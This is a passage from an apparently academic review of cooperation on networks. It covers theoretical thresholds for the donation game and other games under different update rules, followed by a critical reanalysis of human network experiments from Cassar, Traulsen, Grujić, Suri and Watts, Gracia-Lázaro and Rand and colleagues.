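On small graphs, the arrangement of links can still matter if somebody chooses where the cooperators start. Chen and colleagues derived the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio for any starting pattern. For two initial cooperators, the threshold is lower if they are neighbours than if they are placed at random, and it falls further with each neighbour they share. With 16 players who have four neighbours each, the threshold is 7 for random positions. It is about 6.6 for adjacent cooperators on a square lattice, where they share no neighbours, and about 6.2 for cooperators side by side on a ring, where they share two. Adding cooperators in the wrong places can raise the threshold or remove it altogether. On one graph of nine players, a lone cooperator needs a ratio of 28, but no ratio is enough for some patterns with several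 cooperators. As the population grows, the threshold for every pattern converges to k.

Whom players copy matters much more than the arrangement of links. In the models above, players copy the same neighbours they play with. Tarnita and colleagues also list values of σ for players who play on one regular graph and copy on another. If each player has four partners in the game and four people to copy, l of whom are also partners, then in a large population b/c must exceed 16/l for selection to favour cooperation. This threshold is 4 if the two groups are identical, 8 if half of them overlap, and 16 if only one person belongs to both. Without any overlap, selection never favours cooperation, because the players who receive a cooperator's gifts are no more likely than others to share the cooperator's strategy.

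### Two rules under which clustering gains nothing

Ohtsuki and colleagues also found that birth-death updating never favours cooperation. It differs from death-birth updating in who competes with whom. Clustering does not explain the result, since random copying produces the same assortment of 1/(k − 1) under both rules.

Suppose again that half the players on a large graph of degree 4 cooperate. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant place between them. The cooperator has two cooperators among its three other neighbours and the defector has one, so the cooperator leads by b − 4c. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours compare payoffs directly. Their other neighbours are split as before, but the defector now also benefits from the cooperator next to it. The cooperator therefore receives 2b − 4c and the defector 2b,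 which leaves the cooperator behind by 4c whatever the value of b.

Birth-death updating leads to the same comparison. The player who reproduces replaces a neighbour, so the numbers of cooperators and defectors change only when a cooperator replaces a neighbouring defector or the reverse. Which of the two tends to replace the other depends on their payoffs. Because of clustering, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. But the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour, which cancels the advantage.

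Taylor and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of who is harmed when a player gives a benefit to a neighbour. Under birth-death updating, the neighbour has more offspring, which displace the neighbour's own neighbours, including the giver. On average, the players harmed are slightly more closely related to the giver than the player helped. Under death-birth updating, the neighbour instead wins more contests for vacant places, and the losers are its neighbours' neighbours. They are one step further away and, if the population is large enough, less closely related to the giver on average.

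Their exact sum for birth-death updating is −b − c(N − 1), which is negative for all positive b and c. Neither the degree nor anything else about the graph appears in it, so a ring is no better for cooperators than a well-mixed population. The term −b even means that a larger benefit makes matters slightly worse. The corresponding threshold is −(N − 1), as on the complete graph. (Tarnita and colleagues print −1/(N − 1), but this must be a slip, since their own value of σ implies −(N − 1).)

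Chen and colleagues extended the result for birth-death updating to every regular graph and every starting pattern, so no initial placement of cooperators helps either. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019) proved in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* that under pairwise comparison, selection never favours cooperation when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their result covers several ways of sharing costs and benefits, including a total cost that doesn't depend on the number of neighbours.

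What separates the rules is whether a player's own payoff counts. Under death-birth updating it doesn't, because the person who decides compares neighbours only with one another. Ohtsuki and colleagues also considered an intermediate rule, under which the person compares all neighbours and themselves, and may keep their own strategy. A defector next to a cluster of cooperators earns well and now has some reason to stay a defector. In a large population the threshold rises from k to k + 2. Chen proved this as well, and gave the exact condition for finite populations. The table compares the rules for 100 players with four neighbours each:

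| Update rule | σ on large graphs | σ for N = 100, k = 4 | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | 1.61 | 4.26 |
| Death-birth with the option of keeping one's own strategy | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | 1.36 | 6.56 |
| Birth-death | 1 | 0.98 | No ratio is enough |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 0.98 | No ratio is enough |

For people, these rules differ only in small procedural details. McAvoy and colleagues suggest that death-birth updating might describe an organisation where a newcomer replaces someone who leaves and adopts a colleague's habits. Pairwise comparison fits people who meet their neighbours one at a time and can ignore what they see. The theory gives no basis for deciding which description is better, but on a large graph with four neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, the choice between them determines whether selection favours cooperation.

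The null results concern which strategy selection favours in the limit of weak selection. They don't imply that cooperators must vanish under pairwise comparison. In the lattice simulations that Szabó and Fáth describe, cooperators persisted under this rule when selection was moderate, but only if the temptation to defect was very small.

### Games with other payoffs

The b/c > k rule concerns the donation game, but σ extends it to any game with two strategies. Write R for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating with a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator and P for mutual defection. In these letters, as in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (2023), the condition is σR + S > T + σP, or

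σ(R − P) > T − S.

For death-birth updating on a large graph, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Multiplying both sides by k − 1 gives (k + 1)(R − P) > (k − 1)(T − S), and collecting the terms with k gives

k(R + S − P − T) > P + S − R − T.

In a prisoner's dilemma T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so the bracket on the left is negative. Dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the condition becomes

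k < Q*, where Q* = (P + S − R − T)/(R + S − P − T).

The degree k must therefore be less than Q*. In the donation game, the numerator is −2b and the denominator is −2c, so Q* = b/c. For a finite population of N players, with N > 2k, the condition uses k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) in place of k, as before.

For the weak prisoner's dilemma with R = 1 and S = P = 0, Q* is (T + 1)/(T − 1). At T = 1.7 this is about 3.9, so a large graph favours cooperation if players have three neighbours but not if they have four.

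This test compares ρ_C with ρ_D, and in the weak prisoner's dilemma its result can differ from that of the test against 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived a separate condition for the test against 1/N, which for four neighbours holds whenever T is below about 1.92. At T = 1.8, a single cooperator therefore takes over more often than a neutral newcomer would. A single defector among cooperators also does so, and it takes over more often than the cooperator does. With rare mutations, the population spends more than half of its time defecting.

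In Hauert and Doebeli's snowdrift game, R = 1, P = 0, S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r. If r is at most 1/2, the bracket is not negative, and large graphs favour cooperation whatever their degree. Above 1/2, they favour it only if k < (1 + 2r)/(2r − 1), which is 11 when r = 0.6. A large lattice with eight neighbours therefore favours cooperation at r = 0.6, although a well-mixed population does not. But Hauert and Doebeli's simulations of the same lattice produced fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population. Their players compared themselves with one neighbour, and selection was strong. Under weak selection and pairwise comparison, σ is close to 1, and the lattice favours defection, as a well-mixed population does.

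### Games with more than two players

Public goods games model joint efforts by whole groups. On a graph, each player and their k neighbours form a group of k + 1. Every cooperator contributes c to a common pot, and all members share r times the total equally. Each player belongs to k + 1 groups, their own and those of their neighbours, and so also plays with people two links away.

A single σ is not enough for such games, because a game with two strategies and groups of k + 1 players requires k coefficients in general. In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) solved the two-strategy case under death-birth updating, exactly on rings and by pair approximation on graphs with three or more neighbours per player. They found that graphs promote cooperation more than well-mixed populations do for a large class of cooperation games.

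*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) extended pair approximation to any number of strategies, for both death-birth updating and pairwise comparison. In its equations, a strategy spreads under pairwise comparison if its players earn more than their direct neighbours, and under death-birth updating if they earn more than players two links away.

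Inserting the public goods game into their equation for pairwise comparison gives r > k + 1 as the condition for cooperation to be favored. When this holds, a cooperator gets back more than c from every c it contributes, so there is no dilemma. The null result for pairwise comparison in the donation game therefore also holds in the public goods game.

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki added a third strategy, cooperators who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. In a well-mixed population, cooperators who leave the punishing to others outcompete these punishers. On a regular graph, punishment above a certain strength can eliminate defectors, or else the three strategies replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

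These calculations again assume a large graph without triangles, but triangles can affect the results in group games. According to Wang and colleagues' 2026 review, exact results for the public goods game also depend on the clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Pair approximation misses this dependence. A lattice and a random graph of the same size and degree can therefore have different thresholds in group games, even though they have the same threshold in the donation game.

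## 2007 to 2012: experiments that found no effect of the network

Between 2007 and 2012, researchers published six experiments in which people played a social dilemma for money on an artificial network. A social dilemma is a game, like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Five of the teams concluded that the network had not raised cooperation. The other experiment, by Alessandra Cassar, showed a difference between networks, but other researchers doubt that the networks caused it.

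Some teams compared one fixed network with another, to see whether the arrangement of links matters, and others compared fixed neighbours with shuffled ones. A difference in one comparison would not imply a difference in the other.

### One fixed network against another

If people copy whoever earns the most, they should cooperate more on a network than in a closed group, where defectors always earn more than cooperators. *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* (Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2007) tested this prediction with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, varying the size and structure of the neighbourhoods and the information that players received. Some people played on circles and others in groups, according to a later description of the design in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012). People did not cooperate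 more on the circles than in the groups, and with some neighbourhoods they may have cooperated less. Kirchkamp and Nagel concluded that this kind of copying may have been negligible among their players.

*Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007) compared three networks of 18 players over 80 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In the local network, players sat on a ring and interacted with the two nearest people on each side. The small-world network was the same ring with a few links moved at random, which created shortcuts but left most of a player's neighbours linked to each other. In the random network, all links were random and players had four neighbours on average. Players found it hard to cooperate on all three networks and cooperated least on the small-world network. In a separate coordination game, where players gain by making the same choice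 as their neighbours, players did best on the small-world network.

Cassar therefore found a difference between networks in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is weak evidence that network structure affects cooperation. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, point out that she compared total cooperation over all 80 rounds. A group that starts with more cooperation tends to keep its lead, so 80 rounds from one group are closer to one observation than to 80. The gap between the networks was already about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end, and a group's starting level of cooperation has little to do with its network. Cassar also estimated how behaviour depended on clustering and the average distance between players, but these effects were no longer statistically significant once her model accounted for the session each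 game belonged to.

About three groups played on each of her networks, so even a perfect separation between two networks would be weak evidence of a difference. If all three groups on one network cooperated more than all three on another, the probability of a split that extreme by chance, in either direction, would be 10% (2 of 20 equally likely orderings). That is twice the usual limit for statistical significance.

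Suri and Watts compared networks online, using people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They placed 24 people at a time on a network where everyone had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. Every contributed point paid 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 points and the neighbours gained 2 in total. If nobody contributed, everyone earned 10 points per round, and if everyone contributed everything, they earned 24.

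Suri and Watts call this a public goods game. Unlike in theorists' public goods games on graphs, players received nothing from contributions two links away, so it is a donation game in which players chose how much to donate.

The five networks differed in their clustering coefficient, which measures how often a player's neighbours are linked to each other. In the most clustered network, the players formed four separate groups of six, and everyone in a group was linked to everyone else in it, giving a coefficient of 1. The least clustered was a random regular graph with a coefficient of 0.09. The researchers made the three networks in between by exchanging links, first between pairs of groups (0.80), then around a ring of groups (0.60), and finally between randomly chosen places (0.41). Every player had five neighbours in all five networks, so the networks looked the same from a player's own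 position.

Suri and Watts tested whether clustering helps sustain cooperation among people who contribute more when others do. Such people might encourage one another to keep contributing for longer if their neighbours also interact. In 23 games without artificial players, contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks. The differences between the networks were not statistically significant in any round (the smallest p-value was 0.17).

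This result contradicts simulations in which clustering helps cooperators because players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. It is consistent with the weak-selection theory of the donation game, in which rearranging the links of a connected regular graph does not change the threshold for cooperation.

After each round, players saw their neighbours' contributions and their own total earnings, but not their neighbours' earnings. In the separate groups of six, they could have worked out their neighbours' earnings from what they saw. On the other networks, those earnings depended on contributions they could not see, so nobody could have followed a rule that requires knowing which neighbour earned the most.

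To find out why clustering made no difference, Suri and Watts ran 30 more games in which they replaced four players with computer programs, without telling the other players. The programs contributed either everything or nothing in every round, and nearly every human player had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People gave more when that neighbour gave everything and less when it gave nothing, but the effect was about the same in the separate groups as on the random graph. Clustering did make neighbours' contributions more similar, but this could spread low contributions as easily as high ones.

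In another 20 games, Suri and Watts put four generous programs in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others had none. People next to two programs contributed more than people next to none, but less than people next to one program had in the earlier games. Suri and Watts suspect that too much generosity nearby tempts people to take advantage of it. People two links away from the programs contributed slightly less than players in the same positions in games without programs. Cooperation therefore did not spread through the network. Such spreading would have been another way for the network's shape to affect cooperation.

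### Fixed against shuffled neighbours

None of these comparisons included a shuffled control. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, compared fixed and shuffled neighbours, using different people in each condition. They divided 400 first-semester biology students in Germany into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a four-by-four lattice with opposite sides joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Players kept the same positions for all 25 rounds in 15 groups and moved to random positions each round in the other 10. Players learned from the instructions which kind of group they were in.

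For each neighbour, a player earned the following:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | €0.30 | €0.00 |
| Defect | €0.40 | €0.10 |

These are the payoffs of a donation game with a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10 cents, plus a fixed 10 cents per neighbour for every player. After each round, each player saw their own choice and payoff and those of their four neighbours. The students played in 2003 and 2004, before Ohtsuki and colleagues published the b/c > k rule, so nobody could have chosen the payoffs with it in mind.

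In the first round, 70.0% of players with fixed neighbours cooperated, as did 70.6% of those with shuffled neighbours. Cooperation then declined in both conditions. Traulsen and colleagues tested each round separately and found a significant difference only in round 4. It was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests, since 25 tests at the 5% level produce about one false positive by chance.

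Their counts of individual decisions imply that players with fixed neighbours cooperated 27% of the time over the first 24 rounds. We can estimate the difference in cooperation between the conditions from earnings, because a group's average earnings over 25 rounds are €10 plus 20 cents for each percentage point of cooperation. In their 2012 reanalysis of the data, Grujić and colleagues report median earnings of €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with shuffled ones, which suggests a difference of about two percentage points. They found no significant difference in the starting level of cooperation, its rate of decline, or its distribution across players.

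Even if everyone had copied the best-paid neighbour, a lattice this small could not have helped cooperation much. In a square block of four cooperators among defectors, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns €0.60. The defectors along the edge of the block each have one cooperating neighbour and earn €0.70, so the cooperators copy them and the block disappears. If cooperators fill two complete rows, each has three cooperating neighbours and earns €0.90, while each defector earns €0.70, so cooperation takes over the lattice. The outcome therefore depends on whether a pattern like the two rows happens to form.

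In *Humans Playing a Spatial Prisoners Dilemma*, a poster about the same experiment, Traulsen, Milinski and colleagues (2009) simulated players who copy in this way. The simulations predicted only a little cooperation with fixed neighbours and hardly any when neighbours were shuffled every round. People departed from this prediction mainly by cooperating with shuffled neighbours too.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used a much larger lattice and followed Nowak and May's simulations as closely as possible. On a university engineering campus in Leganés, near Madrid, 169 students played the weak prisoner's dilemma on a 13 by 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The instructions called the two choices blue and yellow.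 After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

If players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, a straight front of cooperators advances when the temptation to defect is less than 5/3 of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With these payoffs the ratio is 10/7, so the front advances. When Grujić and colleagues repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a lattice of this size, cooperation either disappeared or spread to nearly everyone, depending on the starting pattern.

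The students played three phases: 47 rounds on a fixed lattice, 60 with shuffled neighbours, and 58 on a fixed lattice again, in new positions. They knew which phase they were in, but not how many rounds it would last. In the first phase, cooperation began above 50%, fell quickly and levelled off after about 25 rounds. With shuffled neighbours, it fluctuated around 20% throughout. When the researchers fixed the neighbours again, it rose to 32% and then fell faster than in the first phase. Cooperation settled at about the same level in all three phases.

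The brief rise in the third phase is the best evidence from this experiment that keeping the same neighbours makes some difference. The start of a new phase doesn't explain the rise by itself, because cooperation did not rise when the shuffled phase began. Grujić and colleagues suggest that some students saw a new chance to establish mutual cooperation with people they would meet again. If so, fixed neighbours encouraged people to try cooperating, but the attempts did not last.

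### A lattice and a network with hubs

The largest experiment combined both comparisons. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 played from the computer rooms of 42 schools in Aragón, a region in north-eastern Spain, on 20 December 2011. The researchers placed 625 of them on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a heterogeneous network, where each had 2 to 16 neighbours. They assigned positions at random across all the schools, so pupils sitting next to each other were unlikely to be neighbours in the game.

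In simulations, networks with hubs had been especially good for cooperation. The heterogeneous network was designed so that the number of players with k neighbours would be proportional to k to the power of −2.7. By this formula, about 57% of the players would have only two neighbours, and about 17 of the 604 would have ten or more.

The game was again the weak prisoner's dilemma. With each neighbour, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 otherwise. Players made one choice per round that applied to all their neighbours. On the lattice, a cooperator on a straight boundary with defectors would earn 21 points and the defector facing it 10, so a solid group of cooperators would have grown if players had copied their highest-scoring neighbour.

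Everyone first played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds in which they moved to a random position before each round. They knew only that each part would last roughly 50 to 70 rounds. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues labelled the choices with colours, never named the game, and gave players up to 20 seconds to choose. If a player took longer, the computer chose instead, repeating the player's previous choice nine times out of ten. The computer made about 10% of all choices.

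After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. The researchers scaled these earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours, so players could not tell how many neighbours the others had. A hub with 16 neighbours, 8 of them cooperators, earned 80 points by defecting. A neighbour with two links saw this as 80/16 × 2 = 10 points.

This adjustment removed one way hubs could have increased cooperation. In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, others copied hubs because their total earnings were so high. In Aragón, hubs did not look unusually successful, so this mechanism could not have worked even if pupils had copied whoever appeared to earn the most. The experiment tested whether people cooperate more on a network with hubs, but not whether they would copy hubs whose full earnings they could see.

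On both networks, cooperation began at about 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and then more slowly to about 30%. When neighbours were shuffled, cooperation was low from the first round. On the heterogeneous network, how often players cooperated was not clearly related to how many neighbours they had, though there were too few hubs to say much about them. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also compared how often individual players cooperated on the two networks and found no statistically significant difference between the distributions.

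Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used the data as a benchmark for language models and published the average shares of cooperative choices:

| | Lattice | Heterogeneous network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 40.5% | 3.7 points |
| Shuffled neighbours | 29.2% | 32.2% | 3.0 points |
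| Difference | 7.6 points | 8.3 points | |

Cooperation was similar on the two networks, differing by 3.7 points. If the players had all acted independently, that difference would be about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. This calculation overstates the evidence, however, because players respond to their neighbours and each network had only one population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the gap to a small difference in how much people cooperated at the start.

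The shuffled rounds support the view that clusters of cooperators did not cause the gap. Players on the heterogeneous network cooperated 3.0 points more even with shuffled neighbours, so only 0.7 points of the gap depend on keeping the same neighbours. The other 3.0 points may reflect differences between the pupils in the two populations, or that pupils on the heterogeneous network had fewer neighbours on average (about 3.2 by the formula, instead of 4).

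Cooperation differed more between fixed and shuffled neighbours, by about eight points on each network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network of contacts seemed to have no influence on the overall outcome. They limited this conclusion to people, but suggested that imposing a network to encourage cooperation might be useless. Their evidence that the lattice and the heterogeneous network produced similar levels of cooperation is much stronger than their evidence that keeping the same neighbours made no difference.

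### What experience did to the shuffled control

The eight-point difference may come from the order of the two parts rather than from the fixed neighbours. The pupils always played with fixed neighbours first, so they had already seen cooperation decline for 51 rounds when the shuffling began. They might have cooperated less in the second part even if their neighbours had stayed the same.

Earlier play can account for the low initial cooperation among the students in Leganés and the pupils in Aragón, who had already played dozens of rounds of the same game. In the German experiment, people with shuffled neighbours had not played before, and 70.6% of them cooperated in the first round, so shuffling alone doesn't make initial cooperation low.

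Averages over whole phases also include the high cooperation of the early rounds. Suppose that cooperation in the fixed phase starts 30 points above its final level and that this excess halves every eight rounds. The excess would add seven points to the average over 51 rounds, even if the final level were the same as with shuffled neighbours. The high start could therefore account for most of the difference in Aragón.

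The order of the phases in Leganés gives a better comparison, because fixed neighbours came both before and after shuffled ones. Cooperation rose, though only briefly, when the students had fixed neighbours again in the third phase. If experience simply reduced cooperation from phase to phase, cooperation should have been lowest in that phase. An experiment in which half the people start with shuffled neighbours would better separate the effects of experience and shuffling. None of the experiments with shuffled neighbours used that design, although Traulsen and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each group only one condition.

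### How large an effect could have escaped notice

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. For that, the number of separate groups often matters more than the number of people, since players in the same group influence one another. The table compares the five experiments for which the group sizes and numbers are clear:

| Experiment | Players per group | Rounds | Comparison | Separate groups |
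|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar | 18 | 80 | Three networks | About 3 per network |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 25 | Fixed and shuffled | 15 fixed, 10 shuffled |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 47, 60 and 58 | Fixed, shuffled, fixed | 1, in all three phases |
| Suri and Watts | 24 | 10 | Five networks | 3 to 8 games per network |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625 and 604 | 51 and 59 | Two networks, fixed then shuffled | 1 per network, in both phases |

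Such a design can detect smaller differences when groups in the same condition vary less. Suppose the groups' average levels of cooperation have a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 15 groups in one condition and 10 in the other, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. With four groups in each condition, the difference would have to be about 12 points to give the same chance. If the standard deviation were ten points, both of these differences would double.

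Traulsen and colleagues could therefore have missed a difference of a few points, and might have missed one as large as the eight points in Aragón. Their results make a difference of 20 or 30 points very unlikely. The experiment also ended after 25 rounds, about when cooperation in Leganés was just levelling off, so it provides little evidence about later rounds.

Suri and Watts had only three or four games on four of their networks. They ran eight on the ring of groups because contributions in two of the games were unusually high. With so few games, they could have detected only a large effect of clustering. The games were also not fully independent, because all the players came from one panel of 152 people, some of whom played as many as 40 times. Suri and Watts found no difference in contributions between experienced players and others.

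In a single large population, such as a lattice of 625 players, people in distant parts of the network hardly affect one another, so average cooperation is more stable than in a group of 16. But without a second population on the same network, we can't measure how much the result would vary. This uncertainty matters more for differences of three or four percentage points than for the prediction that hubs would make cooperation dominant, because cooperation fell to about 30% on both networks.

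The choice of participants limits how far the results apply. Traulsen and colleagues recruited biology students, Grujić and colleagues students on an engineering campus, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues school pupils. Suri and Watts recruited players on Mechanical Turk, who were 32 years old on average and more varied in education. These players also contributed less as the game went on, and Suri and Watts got similar results when they repeated the design of an earlier laboratory study online. Using students may change the overall level of cooperation, but it need not bias a comparison between students randomly assigned to different networks.

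In all the experiments with shuffled neighbours, players had to treat all their neighbours alike, which makes cooperation hard to maintain. Someone with three cooperating neighbours and one defector could not withhold cooperation from the defector without hurting the other three, who might then stop cooperating as well. Theoretical models usually include the same restriction, so it is a fair way to test them, but in everyday life people can often choose whom to help.

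The payoffs may matter even more than the number of groups. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* later argued that earlier experiments had used combinations of payoffs and networks for which theory did not predict cooperation.

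## 2014 to 2025: experiments in which the network did matter

In 2014 David Rand, Martin Nowak, James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis tested this argument with payoffs for which the theory did predict cooperation. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* reported that people on a fixed network kept cooperating if b/c was greater than k. Cooperation declined if b/c was lower, or if players got new neighbours every round. Later experiments support the finding that fixed neighbours can matter, but they don't consistently show that b/c > k is the dividing line.

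### Two experiments on rings

Both experiments placed players on rings, with the same number of neighbours on each side. They played the donation game, with c set to 10 points, and made one choice per round that applied to all their neighbours. They then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned, so they could copy successful neighbours.

For the first experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 109 students at Yale University. Each had two neighbours (k = 2), and b was 60 points, so b/c was 6. The students played 50 rounds in 13 groups of about eight. In seven groups, players kept their positions on the ring; in the other six, the computer shuffled them before every round. Nobody played in both conditions, so the order of the conditions could not affect the comparison, although it may have done in Aragón.

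With fixed neighbours, cooperation showed no significant trend over the 50 rounds (p = 0.290). The trend was significantly more negative with shuffled neighbours (p = 0.030), and people in those groups cooperated less in the second half of the game than people with fixed neighbours (p = 0.039). For a group of average size, the regression implies that people cooperated about 76% of the time in the second half with fixed neighbours and 58% with shuffled ones. A simpler test, which counts each group as a single observation, gives p = 0.032.

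Even the shuffled groups cooperated far more than people had in the Leganés or Aragón experiments, so a high ratio of benefit to cost may raise cooperation whether or not neighbours stay the same.

The second experiment took place online, with 1,163 people from Mechanical Turk. Rand and colleagues set b/c and k each to 2, 4 or 6 and tried all nine combinations with fixed neighbours. They added shuffled controls for the three combinations that satisfy b/c > k, which are a ratio of 4 or 6 with two neighbours and a ratio of 6 with four. Each of the 12 conditions had four groups of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing the number of rounds in advance.

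The table shows the results. The percentages follow from the published regressions for a group of average size.

| | Fixed, b/c > k | Fixed, b/c ≤ k | Shuffled, b/c > k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| Cooperation in round 15 | 53% | 36% | 42% |
| Trend in rounds 9 to 15 | None (p = 0.838) | Falling (p = 0.028) | Falling (p = 0.004) |
| Average assortment | 0.14 | −0.01 | About 0 |
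| Cooperators' payoff minus defectors', per round | −7 points | −43 points | −25 points |

In the last round, people with fixed neighbours cooperated significantly more when b/c exceeded k than when it did not (p = 0.002). They also cooperated more than people in the shuffled controls (p = 0.033). Clusters of cooperators formed only when neighbours were fixed and b/c exceeded k, where assortment was significantly greater than zero (p < 0.001).

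If the share of cooperators is higher by r among a cooperator's neighbours than among a defector's, the cooperator earns k(br − c) more than the defector. The two earn the same when r = c/b, which is 0.17 when b/c is 6 and 0.25 when b/c is 4. The measured assortment, r = 0.14, was slightly too low for equal earnings. Rand and colleagues emphasise that defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators (p = 0.152), but the best estimate is still that defectors earned a little more.

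### How sharp the threshold is

"Stable" cooperation here means that cooperation eventually stopped falling. With b/c above k, it dropped by about 12 points over the 15 rounds, mostly in the first half. The claim of stability online is based on the last seven rounds, which is weak evidence because cooperation in Leganés took about 25 rounds to level off. The Yale experiment was long enough, but it included only one combination of b/c and k.

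In those seven rounds, the trends with b/c above and below k differed by only about 1.3 standard errors, based on the published standard errors, so the fact that one was significant and the other was not doesn't show a difference between them. The difference in trend over all 15 rounds (p = 0.001) and the difference in the last round are better evidence.

A higher ratio could also raise cooperation for reasons unrelated to the number of neighbours. Rand and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with b/c as a control. The difference in the last round shrank but remained significant (p = 0.047), and the difference in trend did too (p = 0.004). They did not control for the number of neighbours, k, in these regressions of cooperation. People had 2.7 neighbours on average in the conditions with b/c > k and 4.7 in the others. Having fewer neighbours might make cooperation easier even without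 a threshold.

The best evidence for a threshold comes from the three conditions in which b/c equalled k. In the last round, people in these conditions cooperated less than people with b/c above k (p = 0.034), and about as much as people with b/c below k (p = 0.355). With four groups per condition, a gradual rise in cooperation could still produce this pattern.

In groups this small, the exact threshold is higher than k. For 24 players, the formula of Taylor and colleagues gives 2.2 for two neighbours and 5.5 for four. All three combinations still exceed their thresholds, but a ratio of 6 with four neighbours does so only narrowly, and would not in a group of 20 or fewer. The online groups ranged from 15 to 34 people. For the Yale groups of about eight, the threshold is 2.9, well below their ratio of 6.

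Everyone in both experiments played on a ring. Under weak selection the arrangement of links shouldn't matter, but Rand and colleagues did not test this with people. They suggest further experiments on other networks.

### The earlier experiments reread

Rand and colleagues then applied the condition to the experiments that had found no effect. For games other than donation games, they compared k with Q*, which replaces b/c. They also included two studies that mainly concerned networks whose links players could change, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) and Wang, Suri and Watts (2012). The last column of the table adds the threshold from Taylor and colleagues' formula, where that formula applies and the group size is clear.

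| Experiment | b/c or Q* | k | Above k? | Threshold for that group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | No | 6.4 |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, larger neighbourhoods | 5 | 10 | No | |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, smaller neighbourhoods | 5 | 4 | Yes | |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No | 7 |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | No | 8.7 |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No | 7.9 |
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | 2 | 3.25 on average | No | |
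| Wang, Suri and Watts | 2.2 | 5 | No | |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | 4.04 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | |

(The value for Suri and Watts seems too low. Their payoffs imply a ratio of 2/0.6, or 3.33, which is still below 5.)

Most of the experiments did not meet the condition, so their results don't contradict the theory. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review that Rand co-wrote, explains the conflict between theory and experiments the same way. Rand and colleagues add that they would not have expected stable cooperation in four of the studies even with a higher ratio, because players did not see their neighbours' earnings.

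Two experiments met the condition, but cooperation still wasn't stable. Group size may be enough to explain this for Kirchkamp and Nagel's smaller neighbourhoods. With four neighbours, a ratio of 5 exceeds the exact threshold only if more than 32 people share a circle. Rand and colleagues argue instead that the players had to work out the payoffs from the choices and earnings they saw, so they probably tried different choices, which breaks up clusters.

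The result on the Aragón lattice is harder to explain. Q* was 5.67, above the exact threshold, which is barely more than 4 for 625 players. Rand and colleagues object that the experiment had only one population on each network, but that hardly explains why cooperation halved on both networks. They also suggest that pupils aged 17 and 18 may have experimented more than older players.

### Random experimentation

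In this literature, experimenting means switching to a strategy that none of a player's neighbours is using. Traulsen and colleagues had found that people do this often, and saw it as a reason why networks fail to promote cooperation. A cooperator who defects in the middle of a cluster earns a lot and damages the cluster. The theory treats such switches as mutations, which raise the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs.

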